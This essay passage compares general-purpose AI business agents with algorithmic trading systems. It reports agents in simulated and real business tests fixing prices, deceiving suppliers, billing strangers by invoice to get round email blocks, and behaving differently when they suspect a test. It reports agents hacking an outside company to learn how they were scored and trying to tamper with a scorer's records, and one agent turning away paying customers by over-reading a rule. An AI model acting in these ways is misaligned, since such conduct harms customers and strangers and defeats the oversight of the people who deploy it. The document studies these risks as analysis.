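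Claude Opus 4.8 comes closest to such a test, because it behaved much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, but earned much less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports price-fixing, but none of the lies or attempts to control competitors seen in Opus 4.7. Most of the lost income was due to incompetence. Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers roughly thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and often left its machine nearly empty. It also paid suppliers about twice as much, perhaps partly because it bargained honestly.

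The conduct of Anthropic's models has not improved steadily either. Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7, but Fable 5 went back to deceiving suppliers. Opus 5 joined cartels in every arena game, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Anyone who lets a new model run a business therefore has to test its conduct, even if the old version behaved well.

### When the agent suspects a test

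Some of this misconduct may happen because the models recognize that the people involved are simulated. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down a cartel because it thought the simulator might punish it for joining, so those refusals are weak evidence of how it would act if it expected no punishment.

Suspecting a test can also lower an agent's score. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, describes the result for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The model recognised the vending-machine test and remembered reading the paper about it, including how the simulator calculates demand. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it suspected a trap. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came 12th.

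Because a model may suspect that it is in a simulation, good conduct there is weak evidence that it would treat real customers well. Bad conduct is stronger evidence, but it may still exaggerate how badly the model would treat people it believed to be real.

### Real shops

Andon Labs and Anthropic have also had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, in an experiment called Project Vend. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the agent could find suppliers, answer requests and manage stock, but lost money in the first phase because it made mistakes and customers talked it into discounts. If the shop bought a drink for $2.00 and normally sold it for $3.00, a 40% discount would please the customer but cut the price to $1.80, so the shop would lose 20 cents on each drink.

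The agent in Project Vend's shop was too generous to the people it dealt with, whereas the agents in the Vending-Bench simulation cheated theirs. This is partly because the simulation used newer models than Project Vend, which began in 2025. It is also because real customers can keep asking for discounts, and a model trained to be helpful tends to give in.

The shop did better in its second phase, but Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed the model, instructions, tools and division of work among agents at the same time, so nobody can say which change helped.

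### Real businesses with no limits on conduct

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in August in which AI agents dealt with strangers on the open internet. Each of the seven models received $300, a computer, an email address, an account with the payment company Stripe, and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." In 72 hours the agents sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers.

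An agent based on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check public software projects for faults. It sent the owners free reports until its email services blocked it. Because Stripe emails every invoice to the customer, the agent then used invoices to get round the block. It sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each and $12,350 in total, to people who had ordered nothing. It considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action".

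An agent based on Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of people who had posted in an online forum that they were looking for work, and repeatedly emailed them about a paid CV-rewriting service. When it reached its email limit, it too began sending invoices, which totaled $81. When Bottleneck Labs learned what both agents were doing, it stopped them and cancelled every invoice.

These agents were willing to bill strangers for unwanted work, which no honest owner would want, and they were too bad at business to earn anything from it. A stronger agent with the same instruction might have found customers honestly, or it might have got strangers to pay for work they didn't want.

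But most agents chose to do nothing for more than half of the three days, and Meta's Muse slept for over 40 hours without a break. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an earlier test in which an agent had 24 hours to "grow this business as much as possible". The agent made some useful improvements to a phone app, spent about $100 of its $350 and gained five users but no new revenue.

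### Winning by selling nothing

Andon Labs began a more restricted test on 30 November 2026, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) lists the rules, which banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives the sales and losses of each business.

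| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra won because it spent the least. An agent that had left all its money in the bank would have beaten every business in the test. Profit over 77 hours is therefore a bad proxy for building a working company, since a new business normally has to spend money before it earns any. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs judged that Astra decided to do so little out of pessimism more than from data. Astra also turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly, so it was not simply exploiting the score.

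Fable 5.2 had a more ordinary problem. Its five businesses spent about $1,711 and took in $698, a loss of $1,013. They spent about $156 for each sale, and the average sale brought in $63. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on their advertisements bought something, compared with the 4% that Faisal gives as typical for businesses run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640, almost enough to cover the spending, which doesn't include the cost of running the models.

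The agents behaved better than in August, but Neon twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form. Fable 5.2 refused to do the same, calling it "a false statement about identity". Neon also promised customers things it did not yet have.

### How much depends on the wording?

The rules may not explain why the agents behaved differently in the two tests. In August, agents told only to make money spammed and billed strangers. In November, the rules banned unsolicited messages, and all 12 sales came through advertisements. The November models were also newer, and their tools and budgets were different. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model that Bottleneck Labs tested with both of its instructions, sent unsolicited messages whether it was told to make money or to grow a business.

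Better evidence would come from running one model many times and changing a single sentence in its instructions. TechRepublic mentions one such experiment, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests how AI systems treat other AI systems they manage. Explicitly telling the models not to coerce those systems reduced the most extreme behaviour in every model tested. This supports telling a business agent plainly not to lie to suppliers or withhold valid refunds, though coercion is a different kind of misconduct and the benchmark's agents had no year-end balance to maximise.

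Even a clear rule may not stop an agent from pursuing its target. Opus 5 recognised during its vending runs that price-fixing could break American competition law, but later proposed price floors anyway. In August, the service providers' email limits did block messages, but they covered only email accounts, and two of the seven agents found that they could reach the same people with an invoice.

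## Where trading systems and general-purpose agents differ

A general-purpose agent that has used up its email allowance can send invoices instead, but a trading program that has reached its order limit has no other way to act. Differences like this affect how much we can learn about general-purpose agents from the history of automated trading, which is also incomplete.

### Which failures become public

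Regulators investigated Knight and Citigroup because their mistakes were large enough to move prices. Smaller failures usually don't become public. Outsiders know about Tyler Capital's half-hour without proper monitoring because researchers studied the firm, and Citigroup's $2.7 million mistake in 2018 might never have become public if the firm hadn't made a much larger one in 2022. The public record therefore probably understates how often trading programs fail and overstates the damage from a typical failure.

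The record of trading accidents also rarely includes the days on which nothing went wrong, which makes it hard to work out how often accidents happen. Fifty accidents over ten years would average one per firm every year if five firms were trading, but one per firm every thousand years if 5,000 were.

A fund that slowly disappoints its clients doesn't make headlines. Commodity trading advisors manage futures funds, many of which trade by computerised rules. In *Fooling Some of the People All of the Time*, Bhardwaj, Gorton and Rouwenhorst (2014) found that these managers earned 6.1% a year above the risk-free rate before fees from 1994 to 2012. After fees, their clients' excess return was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Clients who wanted their savings to grow might call that a failure, but there was no crash to investigate.

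Hedge fund databases have a different gap, because funds choose whether to report to them, and failing funds tend to stop reporting. Suppose 80 of 100 funds earn 8% in a year, while the other 20 lose 30% and close. The survivors average 8%, but all 100 funds average only 0.4%. This *survivorship bias* makes funds look better than they were.

Public databases also omit some very successful funds. *The Hedge Fund Industry is Bigger (and has Performed Better)* (Barth, Joenvaara and colleagues, 2020) combined seven public databases with confidential filings that large American funds must make to regulators. From 2013 to 2016, funds that reported to no public database returned 29% in total, compared with 10% for those that reported to at least one. Before fees, the non-reporting funds had an average alpha of 0.47% a month and the others −0.15%, so greater exposure to known risks doesn't explain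 the gap. The researchers suggest that funds use public databases to attract money, which large funds may not need if they already manage nearly as much as they can invest well.

Hidden funds that had done well tended to keep doing well, while public ones did so much less. A fund's record may therefore predict its later results better than the public databases suggest. The comparison covers all kinds of hedge funds, though, including those where people choose the trades. Only large funds had to file, and they may be large because they had done well, but adjusting for size explained little of the difference.

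### Thousands of very short crashes

Price data can reveal failures that firms do not disclose. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted an event if a price moved at least ten times in the same direction, and by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, at least a dozen per trading day.

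They blamed crowds of fast programs. In their model, traders respond to the last *m* price movements by choosing from 2^(*m*+1) different strategies. If traders have time to consider nine movements, there are 1,024 strategies, so 100 traders will seldom share one. If they have time for only three, there are 16 strategies, so an average of six traders use each one and buy or sell together. In such a crowded market, price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders. In an uncrowded market, four times as many traders produce swings only about twice as large.

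The model fits the finding that events became much more common at durations too short for people to react. But prices alone can't show who was trading.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, proposed a simpler cause. They found 5,529 events in the shares of large American companies in 2007 and 2008. In almost 60% of them, a single market order moved the best available price by at least 0.5%. That doesn't require a crowd of programs, and a person could have sent the order, though the finding doesn't show that one did. Even a small order can move the price that far when the order book is nearly empty. The data recorded times only to the second, so the researchers had to assume that trades within each second were evenly spaced.

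More precise data support the idea that order books were thin. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied 100 heavily traded American shares in 2014 and 100, mostly the same ones, in 2021. Spreads had usually begun to widen before an event, and the largest jumps tended to follow very little trading. The researchers think traders had cancelled limit orders and left gaps in the book, so the next market order made the price jump. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) puts more blame on American trading rules, which protect only the best price on each exchange and allow a kind of order that can run through several prices on one exchange without waiting for a check of prices elsewhere.

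Studies that distinguish high-frequency traders from others mostly find that they don't start these events. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that these traders usually traded against an extreme move in a single share, but added to the pressure when several shares moved at once. *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events* (Desagre, Laly and Petitjean, 2025) found no evidence that they triggered the events, but found that they made them worse. The paper warns that the answer depends heavily on how researchers define an event. An FCA research note found that, in British shares in 2014 and 2015, the firms driving the price appeared to be ones that traded mainly for clients.

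Henrichs and colleagues found 526 of these events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Across 100 shares and about 252 trading days a year, that is an average of one event per share every 48 trading days in 2014 and every 17 in 2021. But 444 of the 2021 events happened in American Airlines shares on one day, during a *short squeeze*, when short sellers rushed to buy back shares. Without those events, the 2021 rate is one every 25 trading days.

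*The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* makes a similar comparison for a single morning. American shares had 13 very short crashes in the first three minutes of trading on 15 October 2014. The most in the same three minutes on any other day in the study was five, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for the number of trades. Most famous trading failures have no such baseline, so they can show that something can go wrong but not how often it does.

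### Six differences

Even a complete record would mostly describe programs that only trade. The table compares them with an agent that has a computer, an email address and some money to spend.

| | Trading program | General-purpose agent | Which way the difference cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | Places, changes and cancels orders | Writes to people, spends money, runs code | Order limits restrict everything a trading program can do, but an agent that meets a limit can look for another route. |
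| Feedback | Prices arrive within a fraction of a second, and losses usually show within a day | Complaints may take weeks or never come | Owners can spot a trading program's big errors sooner, though fast feedback also helps a learner find loopholes. |
| Who bears the losses | Mostly the owner or the owner's clients | Often customers, suppliers or strangers | A trading firm has a stronger financial reason to fix its program. |
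| Undoing an action | The firm can usually sell what it bought, perhaps at a loss | A refund can reverse a sale, but nobody can take back a leaked secret | An agent's routine mistakes may be easier to reverse than a bad trade, but its worst ones may be permanent. |
| Gateway | A firm can check all its orders in one place | Email, payment and web services each handle some of its actions | An agent's owner has to set limits in several places and may miss one. |
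| Its own score | Can change its profit only by trading | Can reason about how it is scored and may be able to interfere | A trading account is harder to falsify than an agent's test result. |

Wang and Saxena call trading actions "financially irreversible", which is true of the losses. Knight could sell its unwanted shares but couldn't get its $460 million back. When two agents billed strangers in August, Bottleneck Labs could cancel every invoice, so general-purpose agents are not more dangerous than trading systems in every respect.

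### Harm outside the budget

A limit on a trading program's position can also limit its owner's losses. If the program can buy at most $1 million of shares and can't borrow or sell short, its owner can't lose more than $1 million. A spending limit gives much less protection with a general-purpose agent. One of the agents in August had a $300 budget but billed strangers for $12,350.

Trading limits don't prevent all harm to others. Hundreds of small sales can crash a price, and programs can collude while placing small orders. But this harm happens through orders and prices, so exchanges and regulators at least know where to look for it. A general-purpose agent, however, may harm people in places its owner isn't monitoring.

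Chiodo and Müller (2025) write in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* that nobody has a complete list of the agents and other programs that might meet online. A developer may test a program carefully without knowing what it will interact with. They give the example of two booksellers whose programs priced the same book on Amazon in 2011. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9963 times the other's, and the other set its own at 1.270589 times the first, so the price rose about 27% a day. At that rate, a $100 book would cost more than $23 million in under eight weeks, and this one reached $23,698,655.93.

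Neither rule was absurd by itself, and one seller may have planned to buy the book from the other after finding a customer. A single 27% rise would have been outside the price bands on American share exchanges, but online bookselling had no such safeguard.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of programs. With *n* programs there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten programs make 45 and 20 make 190. Chiodo and Müller propose registers of deployed programs, licences for developers and closer monitoring. A register would help investigators find an agent's owner, but it might not warn anyone of a problem. In 2007, lenders and regulators knew the names of many quant funds, but outsiders couldn't see that the funds held similar shares.

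### When an agent thinks about its score

A trading program can affect its target without detecting that it does. The program that sold futures in 2010 added to the trading volume that set its pace, but it couldn't plan to change the volume. A language-model agent can think about how somebody will judge its work and look for ways to influence that judgment.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that hundreds of agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into an outside company, Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. A trading firm's order limits would not have prevented this, because the agents were pursuing a score and weren't placing orders. It would be more useful to keep the scoring system out of the agents' reach and block their access to outside computers.

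METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also found that the agents had misunderstood the scoring. They believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions to check that they had solved each task in the intended way. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't set up that check, and the agents could have passed with answers they had already worked out by cheating. They therefore took part in an attack to get past a check that didn't exist. A program that can't reason about how it is scored could not make this mistake.

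### Does understanding the purpose help?

Being able to reason about instructions can also make an agent safer. A rule to sell 9% of trading volume applies whatever the owner's reason for selling. A language model might see the price collapsing, realise that the owner wanted protection from losses at a reasonable cost, and stop to ask. It might also question an order for $444 billion of shares from a trader who normally deals in millions.

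There is some evidence that agents refuse improper actions. In simulated and real businesses, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected every price cartel, and Claude Fable 5.2 wouldn't enter a false date of birth. But an agent can misjudge what its owner wants. GPT-6.2 Astra turned away paying customers because it interpreted a delivery rule too strictly.

An agent may recognise that an action is wrong and still take it if it cares more about its target. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they realised it was unethical and outside their task. They thought it would help the group cheat, and they were generally inclined to help other agents. Of 533 agents that had been using a shared message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. At least one agent refused, calling the activity malicious.

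This is strong evidence that understanding can fail as a safeguard, but it doesn't show how often it fails in ordinary work. The agents' assigned job was to hack test software, and many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. One of the models was an internal one that OpenAI described as highly persistent. An agent that runs a shop might behave differently. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records.

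An agent may also act before it has checked the facts. In 2000, a fake press release cut $2.2 billion from the market value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena showed the release to three recent language models that were managing a shareholding, and all three sold everything. Many investors had reacted the same way in 2000, so the mistake isn't unique to AI. But none of the 15 published trading-agent designs that Wang and Saxena examined describes checking both where a story came from and whether another source confirms it.

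Asking the owner works only if the owner reads the question, and Citigroup's trader left hundreds of warnings unread. An agent would therefore have to ask only about actions that are unusual, expensive or hard to undo.

Hall warned that trading systems trained to follow the regulators' rule book could forget it. Training a neural network on new data can overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Managers would therefore have to keep reinforcing the rules and testing the system. But retraining a model doesn't change a hard limit in separate code.

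Hall's other worry was that a system might learn only to avoid getting caught. At least 20% of the agents whose records METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with those records. In the cases METR saw, they aimed to fool the automated scorer and gave no sign of trying to deceive people. To find out whether an agent behaves well only when it expects a check, a firm could give it a chance to break a rule when it believes nobody will check.
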